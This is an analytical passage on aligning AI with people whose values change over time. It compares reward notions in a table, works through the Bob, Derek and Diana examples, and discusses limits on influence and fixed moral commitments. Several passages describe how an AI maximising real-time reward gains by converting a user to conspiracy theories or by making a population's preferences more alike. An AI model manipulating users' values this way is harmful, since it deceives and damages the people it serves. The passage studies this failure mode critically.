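The transition function gives the probability that the world moves from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and the person's outlook from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$ after the AI takes action $a_t$. The outlook $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as values, beliefs and moods. Each outlook has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so maximising total reward requires specifying which $\theta$ should evaluate each step.

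In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, so he rates the first step of showing him the theories at −100 and each step of doing nothing at 10. Once he has become one, he rates each further step of showing him the theories at 100. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30, while converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that maximises the total of Bob's ratings, each based on the values he holds at the time, will therefore convert him.

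Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count:

| Notion of alignment | Who evaluates the AI's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please. |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | The AI may do anything that people end up endorsing. |
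| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | The AI resists later changes of mind, even good ones. |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI gives up on helping people to improve further, and can still influence them badly. |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their outlook develops | Often the AI can do nothing. |
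| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later steps | The AI may still choose clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later. |
| Privileged reward | One outlook that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it. |
| ParetoUD | Every outlook the person could come to have | Often the AI can do nothing. |

Optimizing for a person's initial reward, meaning the values they start with, is the closest option to a frozen prior. It can still give an AI a reason to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, miserable. Retraining the AI on people's current preferences doesn't reliably help. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and the AI keeps him that way, he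 will express the same preferences every time the developers ask.

Coherent extrapolated volition is a kind of privileged reward. It has the same weakness that Derek's case shows, because pursuing one set of values may require turning a person into someone who doesn't hold those values.

ParetoUD is the most cautious option. It allows an AI to follow a policy $\pi$ only if every outlook rates it at least as highly as inaction:

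$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta$$

$EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged by outlook $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one where switching to another passing policy can't improve the result under one outlook without making it worse under another. Bob's original self rates every policy that shows him conspiracy theories below inaction, so that self vetoes them all and only inaction remains. His converted self likes inaction least, but the rule gives that self no way to reject it. Applied to a whole society, the rule would have let slaveholders veto any help the AI could give with abolition.

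In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has exercised she will want nudges even on days when she is tired. Her rewards change in the same way as Bob's. Many people would say that the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the rewards and how they change must give the same answer in both cases.

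A fixed rule could treat a person's outlook as one of their circumstances, but this doesn't solve the problem. Even if the rule could account for Bob having become a conspiracy theorist, its designers would still have to decide whether his new opinion counts.

These are toy examples with hand-picked numbers, so they prove that each notion can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows everyone's reward functions, which makes its task easier than in reality. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends and children whose values are changing.

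*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that an AI serving many people could also gain by making them more alike, because a group with less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy. Tomašev and colleagues use simulations to extend the question from one user to a population, but the simulations don't settle whose values should count.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that an AI can't avoid influencing people and shouldn't try to. They would let it pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits. It shouldn't set a person's short-term wants against their deeper values or lead them into a life they will later regret. It shouldn't change them too much or too fast, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

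This is an improvement because it uses information that the rewards leave out. The conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while exercise doesn't have that effect on Diana's. The limit on regret adds less, because Kanwal and Tran have the person judge the change by their final outlook, and Bob doesn't regret it once he believes the theories.

The limit on change compares a person's expected outlook under the AI's policy $\pi$ with what it would have been under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, often one of minimal intervention:

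$$d\big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le\delta_{\max}$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two outlooks and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest difference allowed. Suppose a German's hostility to Jews would have risen from 20 to 70 on a 100-point scale without any assistant, and an honest assistant would have held it at 50. The difference is 20 points, so under a limit of five the assistant could not help that much. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's values are already developing in harmful ways, as with discrimination. They concede that deciding which changes are improvements requires further moral commitments.

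Researchers also need practical criteria for telling good influence from bad. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, proposes some. A user has learned something if they reflect on the AI's view, work it into their own thinking and feel that the result represents their values. Correcting a factual mistake is also legitimate, even if it shifts the user's values. These criteria are sensible, but a person who has been skilfully manipulated may also feel that the new values are their own.

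A change in values can last without being an improvement. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots steered people towards either stricter or more lenient moral judgements. The shifts persisted for 14 days, but opposite changes on the same question can't both be improvements.

### Keeping some commitments fixed

If no general rule separates good changes in values from bad ones, developers could still have a system follow most changes but never help with torture or with persecuting people for their religion or race. According to Buchanan and Powell's theory, people are most likely to abandon such protections when they feel threatened, which is a good reason to fix them in advance. *Butchering Benevolence* criticises the theory for conceding that inclusive values fail under harsh conditions, where they matter most. It recommends institutions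 that protect moral gains even when people's sympathies shrink. A system that refuses, for example, to draw up lists of Jewish shopkeepers would be a small institution of this kind.

*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. Even humanity's extrapolated wishes could not override this floor, so the system would stay honest if idealised people turned out to favour kind lies. The paper allows different values above the floor. It defends the floor as useful for almost any set of goals, so it does not have to prove that some goals are better than others.

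That defence doesn't extend to opposing cruelty, because a government that persecutes a minority also benefits from accurate records, competent officials and predictable rules. Opposition to cruelty has to rest on a moral claim, such as that severe suffering is bad for anyone who undergoes it. Few moral claims have wider support, and a system would probably do less damage by wrongly keeping this one than by wrongly giving it up.

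Constitutions show why it matters who chooses which values to fix in place. Since 1949, the German constitution has forbidden any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity. The American constitution of 1787 forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Delegates from slaveholding states had insisted on protecting the trade, and the people it enslaved were not represented at the convention.

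AI companies currently choose most of their own systems' commitments. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a system can improve outcomes and still lack legitimate authority if the people subject to it don't accept its rule as rightful. According to *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), democratic government requires that people can challenge important decisions through recognised procedures. Both points favour a short, public list of prohibitions that outsiders can contest. But if outsiders can easily change the list, a persecuting majority can change it too.

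One compromise would be to let people add groups to the protected list by an ordinary procedure but make it very difficult to remove one. This rule would have allowed the abolition of slavery and obstructed the Nazis. It would work less well when two protections conflict. Adding fetuses to the list, for example, would also restrict what pregnant women may do, so each side in the abortion debate could say that it was extending protection and the other was taking it away.
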